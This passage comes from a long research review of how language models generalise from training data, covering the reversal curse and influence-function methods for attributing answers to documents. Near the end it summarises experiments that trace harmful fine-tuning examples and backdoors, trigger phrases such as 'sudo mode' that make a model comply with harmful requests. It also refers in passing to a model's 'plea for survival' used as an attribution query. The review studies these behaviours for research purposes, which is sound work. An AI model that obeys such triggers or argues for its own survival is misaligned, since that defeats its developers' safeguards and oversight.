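In the reversed sentence, the model predicts "Zorald Pfaff" before anything about Astrobia has appeared, and then predicts the description from the name. It never predicts the name from the description, which is what the query requires.

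Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism for this. The lower layers begin to represent the text the model has already read, and the upper layers work out what comes next. Training on the reversed sentence would therefore store information about Zorald Pfaff in the lower layers and information about the presidency in the upper ones. To answer the query, the model needs the reverse. The layers have separate weights, so updating one doesn't change the other.

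The team offered this as a hypothesis and cautioned that the scores could miss nonlinear learning, because they reflect only small changes around the final parameters. Such learning could include a reorganization of the model's representations during training that lets it generalize across word orders. Checking this requires training a model on facts in one order and testing it in the other.

### The reversal curse in trained models

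Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, did this with facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact in the first two groups had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

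When the test prompts kept the order used in training, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time and the right description 50.0 percent of the time. When the prompts reversed that order, its accuracy was 0.1 percent or lower. Across four model sizes with three training runs each, the probabilities of the correct name and a random one did not differ significantly on the reversed prompts.

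The same problem occurred with instructions, which are more relevant to an assistant's behavior. Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy stayed below 7 percent when the form was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which the researchers attributed to chance.

Knowledge from pretraining shows signs of the same effect. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, since many facts are too rare to appear in both orders.

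The fine-tuning experiments make it unlikely that the order effect is just an error in the influence scores. They involved real training, so nonlinear learning could have produced the reversed facts, but it didn't. However, the experiments used isolated facts and far less data than pretraining.

### When models can reverse a fact

Models have little trouble reversing a fact when it is in the prompt. GPT-3 models of every size scored between 97 and 100 percent this way in the celebrity experiment. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found the same contrast in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt and close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning on it. So the models can work out that one statement implies the other, but training on the statement doesn't make the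 implication available later.

The same researchers found a partial exception when facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories from real relationships between animals and objects, but replaced the words with nonsense. A model fine-tuned on it did better than chance on reversed facts, and other facts in the hierarchy may have helped it infer the answers. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Ordinary writing about helping people is full of connected statements like these, so the problem may affect a value less than an isolated fact about Astrobia.

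Reasoning before answering helps for a similar reason. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out what it remembered before answering. The model did well when it could combine several facts, even on material outside the reasoning training. When it could answer only by directly reversing a learned fact, it guessed and checked. Asked which celebrity was a record-breaking free-diver, it went through an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others, recalling each one's description from the name. Guessing and checking beat ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, well below the model's accuracy with the facts in its prompt.

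Small changes to the training data can also make a large difference. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 made-up couples. When they trained it only on statements like "Alice's husband is Bob", it almost never named Alice as Bob's wife. When they added statements that carry no new information, such as "the name of Bob is Bob" and "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice", accuracy rose to about 50 percent.

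They also proved that this works in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. The proof relies on gradient descent's tendency to find weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower for simpler matrices. In a two-person example, the columns of the weight matrix stand for the name the model reads (Alice, Bob) and the rows for the name it answers with. The unknown weight b is the one for reading "Bob" and answering "Alice".

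| Training data | Weights, row by row | Nuclear norm | Smallest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice → Bob only | (0, b), (1, 0) | 1 + b | b = 0 |
| With Alice → Alice and Bob → Bob | (1, b), (1, 1) | √(4 + (1 − b)²), for b from 0 to 1 | b = 1 |

The simplest solution has no link from Bob to Alice in the first case but includes one in the second, although no training example stated it. An attribution method that considers documents one at a time could easily miss this kind of effect, because the uninformative statements help only in combination with the others.

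In the real model, success depended heavily on the wording of the added statement and the length of the names. When the statement was "the name of Alice is Alice" instead of the longer version, the model never learned the reversal, and about 60 percent of the time its answer was that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the "names" were single-token numbers but only 10 percent for names of three tokens. If the model had learned marriage as a general two-way relation, its accuracy shouldn't depend on how many tokens a name has.

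### Correct in both directions, but stored twice

A model that answers in both directions may still not have a single concept of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two training methods that reduce the reversal curse. One was masked language modeling, where the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other gave an ordinary next-token model a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. Most facts appeared in both orders during training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one.

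| Test facts | Masked language model | Next-token model with masked copies | Either method, with the first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative. The model learned to answer the reverse question only when training required it to predict the name that came first in the original sentence.

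The researchers then compared the models' internal representations of each fact and its reversal. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the step between them from a step to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two separately, though the researchers can't rule out a nonlinear link.

Architecture doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion language models also show the reversal curse, even though they can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The paper traces this partly to training that hides fragments of a name instead of the whole name. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* adds that an edit made for one direction can fail to affect the reverse query even when the architecture can represent both.

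Some sensitivity to order is correct. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, "B is A" isn't always a valid reversal of "A is B". All dogs are mammals, but a model would be wrong to conclude that all mammals are dogs.

### Paraphrases against sentences with the same words

The order experiments concern what a model learns from a sentence. A related question is whether a model represents two sentences as similar because they mean the same thing or because they share words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three sentences:

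- **Original:** "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- **Paraphrase:** "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- **Distractor:** "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A model passed at a given layer if its representations of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. The team used 4,752 groups of these three sentences, in which the distractor changed an object, an attribute or a relation. Another 125,000 comparisons used prompts about facts. In most of these, the distractor was the same question about someone else.

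Pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth. The two versions performed similarly up to about the middle of the network, after which the instruction-tuned models improved faster. Post-training therefore seems to help the later layers separate meaning from wording, but failures on the harder groups remained common even near the output. Models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning were almost perfect on the factual prompts but still struggled with changed attributes and relations.

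The middle layers did badly on this test, which is surprising because Grosse and colleagues found that influence was most thematic there. The two results are compatible if the middle layers capture a text's theme better than its specific meaning. For example, the cupcake distractor keeps the original's theme but swaps the child's actions. The studies also used different models, and Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between representations rather than the effect of training.

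Their model-editing experiment comes closer to training because it changes the weights. Editing a fact changed the model's top prediction for 56.6 percent of unrelated prompts that shared wording with the edit and 49.3 percent of those that didn't. The difference suggests that updates spread partly through shared words, but it is small compared with the edit's effect on both groups.

### What remains of "abstract"

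The desert story can still count as abstract generalization if that means influence between texts with different words. The paraphrases of the Astrobia fact are also evidence of abstraction in this sense. But a model can generalize across wordings and languages and still depend on which part of a statement comes first. It can also recognize a theme but confuse who did what. Calling an influence "abstract" is therefore informative only if one specifies which changes of form, such as rewording, translation or reordering, it persists through.

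The order of situation and response may matter for values. In the story about the lonely widower and his neighbor's dinner invitation, the situation comes first, as it does when a user mentions loneliness and the assistant encourages contact with others. An essay that praises dinner invitations and only later mentions lonely people reverses this order. If values behave like the instructions in the Llama-1 experiment, the essay could influence the assistant's reply much less than the story does, even if both express the same concern.

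## Procedures and facts: what mathematical and factual answers draw on

Whether a desert story has the same theme as a plea for survival is partly a matter of judgment. Mathematics leaves less room for judgment because a researcher can check whether a training document contains the answer to a sum or the method for solving it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this to turn the question of whether answers are abstract or retrieved into predictions about influence scores.

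If a model retrieves the answer to 7 × 3, a few documents containing "7 × 3 = 21" should have a large influence on that answer and little on the answers to other multiplication problems. If the model has learned to multiply, many documents should each have a small influence, and those that help with one problem should help with others. Ruis and colleagues examined whether the same documents influence the answers to many questions of one type, how much influence single documents have, and whether the answer appears in the most influential documents.

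### Eighty questions and five million documents

The team studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. These 2024 models could reliably solve only simple problems, so the results describe how that generation handled school mathematics. The team kept only tasks on which a model got at least 80 percent right. They tested the smaller model on two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and on finding the slope of a line through two points. They tested the larger model on the same slope questions and on linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91.

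Each model got 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain. It answered half of the factual questions wrongly. The 20 control questions resembled the others but contained their own answers, as in "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

For every query, the team used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. It drew six documents from each training batch so the sample would resemble the full data. The scores covered the model's whole written working as well as the final number.

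To compare long answers with short ones, the team divided each score by the answer's information content in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. For example, a document with a score of 0.1 for a 20-nat answer has an influence of 0.005 per nat. The division also partly offsets the weak-gradient problem that Yu and colleagues described, because a token that the model predicts with confidence contains few nats. However, it helps only with tokens in the answer, not those in the training documents.

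### Whether the same documents help with many questions

For each pair of queries, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two lists of 5 million scores. The correlation averaged 0.32 among the smaller model's slope questions, compared with 0.06 among its factual questions and 0.03 among the larger model's factual questions. The control question about a line with a slope of -22 had an average correlation of 0.05 with the smaller model's slope questions, so words like "slope" probably don't account for most of the shared influence.

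Formatting accounts for some of the correlation. Two slope answers from the larger model were identical except for their numbers, and their correlation was 0.89. A pair from the smaller model had the same final answer but different line breaks, and its correlation was 0.55. The highest correlation between two factual queries, 0.63, was between those asking for the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. Both answers were short sentences ending in a quoted word.

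The team therefore counted how many pairs of questions had a higher correlation than any found with an unrelated type of query. Each task had 20 questions, which makes 190 pairs.

| Model and task | Pairs above the comparison level | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, arithmetic | 84 | 44% |
| 7 billion, slopes | 120 | 63% |
| 35 billion, slopes | 138 | 73% |
| 35 billion, linear equations | 34 | 18% |

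Ruis and colleagues concluded that superficial features mostly explain the correlations for linear equations. The case for a shared procedure is much stronger for slopes, but those answers tend to follow the same layout as well as the same method. Separating their effects would require solutions that use one method in very different formats.

### How much influence each document has

Single documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and that influence varied less between questions. The difference was larger in the 35-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models generalize from a broader set of documents when they reason.

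This is the least convincing of the three results. The control questions also had higher and more variable influence than the reasoning questions, though they required no recall or calculation, so high influence per nat is not specific to retrieval. In the larger model, the top documents also held a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning drew on more documents. The team suspects noise. For the slope question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was a page about lunar eclipses over a Pacific island.

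### Whether the top documents contain the answer

The researchers had a more capable Cohere model read the 500 most influential documents for every query, then checked its findings by hand. These documents contained the answers to 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, respectively, even though the team also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents.

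The top documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the problem. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the slope between two points, using variables instead of numbers. Documents with a slope procedure in code or mathematics were in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's.

A page of worked exercises on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It contains the step 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12, but most of those 11 questions didn't need that subtraction, so the page probably helped because of its method. By contrast, a pest-control page that calls fly larvae maggots ranked sixth for the question about larvae and wasn't in the top ten for any other query.

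However, documents can't rank highly if they are missing from the sample. In a wider search, the team found lower-ranked documents with at least one needed step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such steps. We can therefore learn a fair amount about arithmetic from the absence of answers in the top 500, but little about the other two tasks.

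The wider search also weakens the contrast with facts. For the smaller model, the researchers found 43 documents that contained a step of a reasoning answer, and 9 of them (21 percent) were among the 1,000 most influential. For factual answers, 35 of 73 documents (48 percent) ranked that high. A random document would have a 0.02 percent chance of doing so. The team searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly, which inflates both shares. Even so, the models may have retrieved some individual steps while following a general procedure.

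Ruis and colleagues acknowledge the opposite explanation, that the models learned to reason from documents too rare to appear in the sample. They consider it unlikely because the documents they found were relevant and the correlations were strong, and mostly absent for the control questions. It would also be odd for a model to learn subtraction of small numbers from very rare text.

Retrieving a fact also differs from surface matching. The influential documents for the question about the tallest mountain included a Portuguese news report about a climber on Everest. The team found answers in other languages eight times for the smaller model and four times for the larger. It probably missed others because it noticed them only when a keyword matched.

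### The retraining check and the missing fine-tuning data

To check that the scores identify documents that matter, the team removed high-scoring examples from fine-tuning sets and retrained on the rest, repeating this five times for each setting. One test used another Cohere model, with 7 billion parameters, and 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. Accuracy fell to 38 percent when the team removed the 2,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest, compared with 57 percent when it removed 2,000 at random and 43 percent when it removed 2,000 chosen by gradient similarity. In a multiple-choice test, the team removed 2,500 of 10,000 examples, and accuracy was 74 percent with EK-FAC, 81 percent with random removal and 79 percent with gradient similarity.

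EK-FAC therefore found examples that affected accuracy, although its advantage over gradient similarity was often small. The check used fine-tuning data and large groups of examples, so it doesn't show that removing the JavaScript function from pretraining would make either model worse at calculating slopes.

In the main study, fine-tuned models wrote the answers. The team calculated the queries' gradients from those models, but took the documents' gradients and the Hessian from the pretrained versions. To combine them, the team assumed that fine-tuning did not constrain some directions in the parameters more than others. The team also left the fine-tuning documents out of the ranking because earlier work had found that fine-tuning mainly enhances existing abilities.

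Ruis and colleagues left out post-training. That is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for values, since developers use post-training to shape how an assistant treats people. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to this stage, using a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematics and code. It also measures the influence of single sentences by deleting each one and recalculating the example's score. The same approach could identify which sentence of a counseling demonstration contributed most to a reply.

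### Almost no agreement between the two models

The two models shared 36 prompts, and the correlation between their scores for the same prompt averaged 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, where both models gave identical answers. Ruis and colleagues connect the low correlation to the 2023 finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text.

The result is hard to reconcile with Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that small and large models respond similarly to changes in training data. They also used attribution scores from small image classifiers to predict how the largest one would respond to different training sets drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Scores from networks a thousand times smaller predicted its responses almost as well (a correlation of 0.19) as the large network's own scores did (0.21).

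Both correlations are low, so individual scores probably contain a lot of error. If much of that error is specific to each model, two models could learn from similar documents and still produce unrelated rankings. The same error could raise correlations between similar queries within one model, so the control questions are essential to the shared-influence test.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change a prediction

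The search for answers in the top documents assumes that a document stating a fact should influence the model's answer about it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on 5,415 facts in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then searched all 365 million passages of the training text rather than a sample that could have left out relevant passages.

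Their method, TrackStar, compares the corrected gradients of a passage and a query. Write g(d) for the passage's gradient and g(q) for the query's. The score is

S(d, q) = g(d) · g(q) / (‖g(d)‖ · ‖g(q)‖)

The corrections give less weight to parameters whose gradients are usually large and to directions that all the queries share, such as those that come from the wording of a question template. TrackStar also compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers so that it can store them for later queries.

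Dividing by the gradients' lengths can reverse the ranking of two training texts. If the query gradient has length 1, a long, repetitive page with a gradient of length 100 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query has a dot product of 5. A short, relevant sentence with a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 has a dot product of only 3. After the division, the sentence scores 0.6 and the page scores 0.05.

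Chang and colleagues evaluated each method in two ways. To check whether the retrieved passages state the fact, they used a language model trained to judge whether one text supports another. To measure influence, they trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
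|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Dot product, no length correction | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had more than twice the effect on the model's predictions. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those that the dataset marked as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

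Whether a text contains the answer to a query doesn't depend on the model, but its influence is the effect it would have on a particular model in its current state. If the model already knows that Munich is in Germany, another sentence saying so would change it little. For a query about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country, TrackStar's top passage was a record listing for an orchestra in Amsterdam.

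A passage can also influence an answer without stating it. For the city where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, one influential passage was a comment on a song by another Alemayehu that mentions Addis Ababa. The model may have guessed from the name. For the native language of a Dutch writer, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports the answer indirectly. Some results were noise, and for the city where Cadillac began, one of these was a podcast about comics and video games.

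The one-step test somewhat favors gradient methods. For a small step, the change in the answer's log-probability is roughly a dot product of gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures how a passage would change the finished model, so a passage that taught the model a fact early in training could score poorly.

As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that larger models had more abstract influences. Grosse and colleagues also found that for simple factual queries, influential passages still matched on words at every model size. Together, the studies suggest that influential passages become more relevant to the query as models grow, and for a name or a date, the most relevant passage is one that states it. Ruis and colleagues found answers less often for their larger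 model, but they had asked it more obscure questions.

*Under the Influence* criticizes both 2024 studies for not explicitly verifying that high-scoring examples have the property relevant to the behavior. This criticism seems too harsh on Chang and colleagues, who did check which passages state the fact, but it applies to the more general claim that a document is influential because of the procedure it contains.

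### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can test the procedural account without influence scores by adding material to the pretraining data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model whose training data included worked solutions of at most ten steps. The model did significantly better than the original version and also solved problems that needed more steps, including one with 11. This supports the idea that models learn procedures from examples, since no inserted solution was long enough to copy for the longer problems.

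*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) estimates whether reasoning or retrieval dominates a model's answers by using misleading cues in its written reasoning and poisoning what it retrieves. Reasoning was more dominant in larger models and in those trained with reinforcement learning. The balance can therefore vary by model as well as by question, and results from the two Cohere models may not carry over to newer ones.

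Better influence estimates can also bring a ranking closer to word search. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents for 100 everyday prompts. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the influence method EK-FAC and the word-search method BM25 shared 11 percent of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. When the team left out the Hessian, the overlap fell to 1 percent. This suggests that word matches may not be just errors that a better method would remove. But the overlap ranged from almost complete for some queries to none for others, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

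Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) present the most serious complication for the procedural account in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. When they made the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model begin its answers with "Okay" after a blank line, its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 42 to 78 percent. In the later part of the model's pretraining data, 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples began with that word.

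The team then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and repeated this part of the training. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy was 37.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited version. "Okay" still worked, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. When the researchers edited the data again so that "Okay" introduced questions, the model wrote a new question after that opening, and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent.

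In this case, the model had a general procedure, but an arbitrary word could determine whether it used that procedure. An influence ranking for the written solution might list only good explanations of mathematics and not reveal this dependence. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety, where different opening words led to refusal or compliance and corresponded to different types of training data. A model could likewise learn a general way of responding to distress but use it only after a familiar phrase.

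### Applying the three tests to values

The shared-influence test transfers best to values. A researcher could compare replies to a lonely user, a user hiding an illness from relatives and a user exhausted from caring for a parent. The controls would use similar words where nobody needs care, such as in a complaint about a poor phone connection. If the same documents influence the caring replies but not the controls, the caring replies have something in common besides vocabulary. That could be a concept of welfare, but also a sympathetic tone or a familiar layout, so the researcher would need to vary tone and layout across the replies. A low correlation between the replies' influence scores would suggest that the model learned each kind of reply separately, unless the scores were too noisy to show a connection.

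Influence per nat is easy to calculate for a caring reply but hard to interpret. A low value would mean that many documents each contributed a little, which one would expect whether the model had learned a concept from thousands of stories or a stock phrase from thousands of websites. A high value would suggest that the reply depends on particular documents, but someone would still have to read them to find out whether they share the reply's wording or its concern.

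A lonely person's message has no single correct reply, so the search for answers can't be applied to it directly. The closest substitute is to search the most influential documents for near-copies of the reply's sentences. The search would also have to include post-training demonstrations. Near-copies would support surface matching, but their absence would count only against recitation, as in the 2023 study's search for copied sentences.

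## Whether influence scores predict what retraining does

Comparing influence scores across caring replies is useful only if the scores correctly predict how retraining without a document would change those replies. The predictions are accurate for simple statistical models like logistic regression but often wrong for neural networks, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### Where the derivation departs from real training

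The derivation assumes a unique minimum, which large networks lack. Retraining from a new random start can lead to different parameters with almost the same loss, and the formula doesn't describe those parameters.

Stopping training early adds to the problem because a network that is still improving will change with more training, whether or not anyone removes a document. A retraining test can therefore mix the document's effect with the effect of the extra training.

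Negative curvature can reverse the sign of an influence score. In the earlier two-parameter example, document B scored 2 because its gradient lay along a direction with a curvature of 1. If the loss curved downward there, with a curvature of −1, the same document would score −2. A curvature of 0 would mean dividing by zero. A network that stopped training early can have both negative-curvature and zero-curvature directions.

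EK-FAC's linear approximation removes the negative curvature and damping removes the zero curvature, but damping can also greatly change a score. In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, the undamped formula multiplies a document's gradient by 100. With a damping of 0.45, it multiplies the gradient by about 2.2, so documents whose gradients lie mainly along flat directions lose most of their influence.

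### Tests on image classifiers

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. They removed one training example, continued training from the finished parameters and recorded how the loss on a test example changed. They measured how well the scores ranked these changes with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

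The smallest network classified iris flowers, and the team could compute its Hessian exactly. Removing weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.508, and widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. Errors in approximating the Hessian can't explain these drops.

On handwritten digits, the correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss. Results varied a lot between images, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network. Weight decay didn't reliably improve the correlation. On a set of small color photographs, ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

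The worst results came from ImageNet, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. However, retraining was a poor standard of comparison there. When the team trained the network for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one of 1.2 million images would probably not have an effect that large, so the low correlations partly reflect noise from the retraining. Three years later, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still considered the reason for the fragility unclear.

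In the small digit network, the scores predicted retraining much better for the most influential examples than for those at the 30th percentile, which is mildly reassuring for studies that publish lists of top documents. Errors in these predictions would mostly add noise to a claim about values, by putting irrelevant documents on the list without obviously favoring shared words or shared themes.

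### The proximal Bregman response

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished network. The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training early. The other two parts are calculation errors. Linearization error comes from treating a curved response as a straight line, and solver error comes from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

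The team measured each part of the disagreement on tasks that included regression, image classification and a two-layer language model. The three gaps accounted for most of it, and the two errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. For the language model, stopping training early contributed most to the disagreement.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the result of retraining. They called it the proximal Bregman response function. In words, it describes how the finished network would change if someone gave one document slightly more or less weight while holding the network's other predictions, and its parameters, close to where they were. With θˢ for the finished parameters and yᵢ(θ) for the network's output on training example i, it is the θ that minimizes

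(1/N) · Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) + ε · L(d, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where λ is the damping and ε is negative for removal. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output y has moved from the old output yˢ:

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)ᵀ · (y − yˢ)

Here ℓ is the example's loss as a function of the output. Suppose the finished model gives "people" a probability of 0.8 as the next word and "machines" 0.2, and a change in the parameters shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. If the training text says "people", the ordinary loss falls from 0.22 to 0.11. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.04, because it penalizes any change in the prediction, including an improvement.

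This objective avoids the problems with the original derivation. The divergence and the distance term both have zero slope at θˢ, so the finished parameters are at a minimum when ε is 0, however early training stopped. Differentiating as before gives

−∇f(θˢ)ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(d, θˢ)

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian without negative curvature, and I is the identity matrix. Researchers were already computing this expression. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts it, the damped formula gives the exact influence on a different object.

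Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes, measured in three ways. The Spearman correlations below are for handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
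| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The team deleted only 20 examples per network, so most of the smaller correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished network gave similar results, but they checked highly ranked examples. Random examples have smaller effects, which other differences between training runs can hide more easily.

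*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the proximal Bregman response, which Bae and colleagues proposed in their reply, as a classical answer to the original formula's poor performance. Grosse and colleagues used it as the target of their 2023 scores. The desert story's score therefore estimates how the finished 52-billion-parameter model would respond to a little more training on that story. The score supports the claim that the story and the plea for survival now depend on some of the same parameters. It is much weaker evidence that stories like this originally taught the model to talk of survival, since the passages that did so may no longer score highly.

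The curvature term could also make a ranking favor themes. According to *Steering by Influence*, the correction favors influence specific to a concept over changes that broadly disturb the model. A stock phrase or a common layout affects predictions on many documents, so the correction would probably lower its score. That may help a researcher find what is distinctive about an answer, but it would also discount stock phrases when the researcher wants to know whether the answer is made of them.

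### Fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence scores on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model on a small dataset in which some examples should clearly matter most for a given query, then checked how often the top-ranked example was one of those.

In one task, the team mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and looked for the source of a harmful answer. In another, it looked for training examples in the same category as the query, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. The last task used backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model comply with harmful requests. The correct examples were those containing the same phrase as the query. The team compared two influence estimates and plain gradient similarity with representation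 similarity, a simpler method that ranks examples by how closely the model's internal activations for them match those for the query.

| Task (Llama 2) | Three gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, about 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten grammatical changes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
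| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with one phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with five phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

For an answer about how to commit insider trading, the gradient methods ranked harmless examples first, one about recycling paper and another about linear regression. Representation similarity ranked instructions for stealing someone's identity first. That example shares the query's theme, but both prompts also begin "Give step-by-step instructions", so the match could come from meaning or wording. Representation similarity also missed more harmful examples than the table suggests. When Mistral's data contained few harmful examples, the method's top-ranked example was correct 96 percent of the time, but it placed only 16 percent of the harmful examples near the top of its ranking.

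Li and colleagues proposed three causes, one of which is approximation error. They argue that when fine-tuning trains only a small set of added parameters, most directions have almost no curvature, so damping dominates and the inverse Hessian is nearly constant. The influence formula then reduces to gradient similarity, which is consistent with the two approaches often giving similar results. But the argument doesn't hold for the few directions with strong curvature. With a damping of 0.1, the formula multiplies gradients by 10 in a flat direction and by only 0.12 in one with a curvature of 8.

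Another proposed cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated between checkpoints during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed high.

The team considers the last cause the most fundamental, which is that a change in parameters need not track a change in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the examples were harmless or harmful, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless examples and by 90.71 points with the harmful ones. This comparison isn't quite a test of influence scores, because their formula multiplies the parameter shift by the gradient of the answer's log-probability and so takes into account the shift's direction as well as its length. A better version of the objection is that a small change in the log-probability of one answer may be a poor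 guide to how often the model behaves that way.

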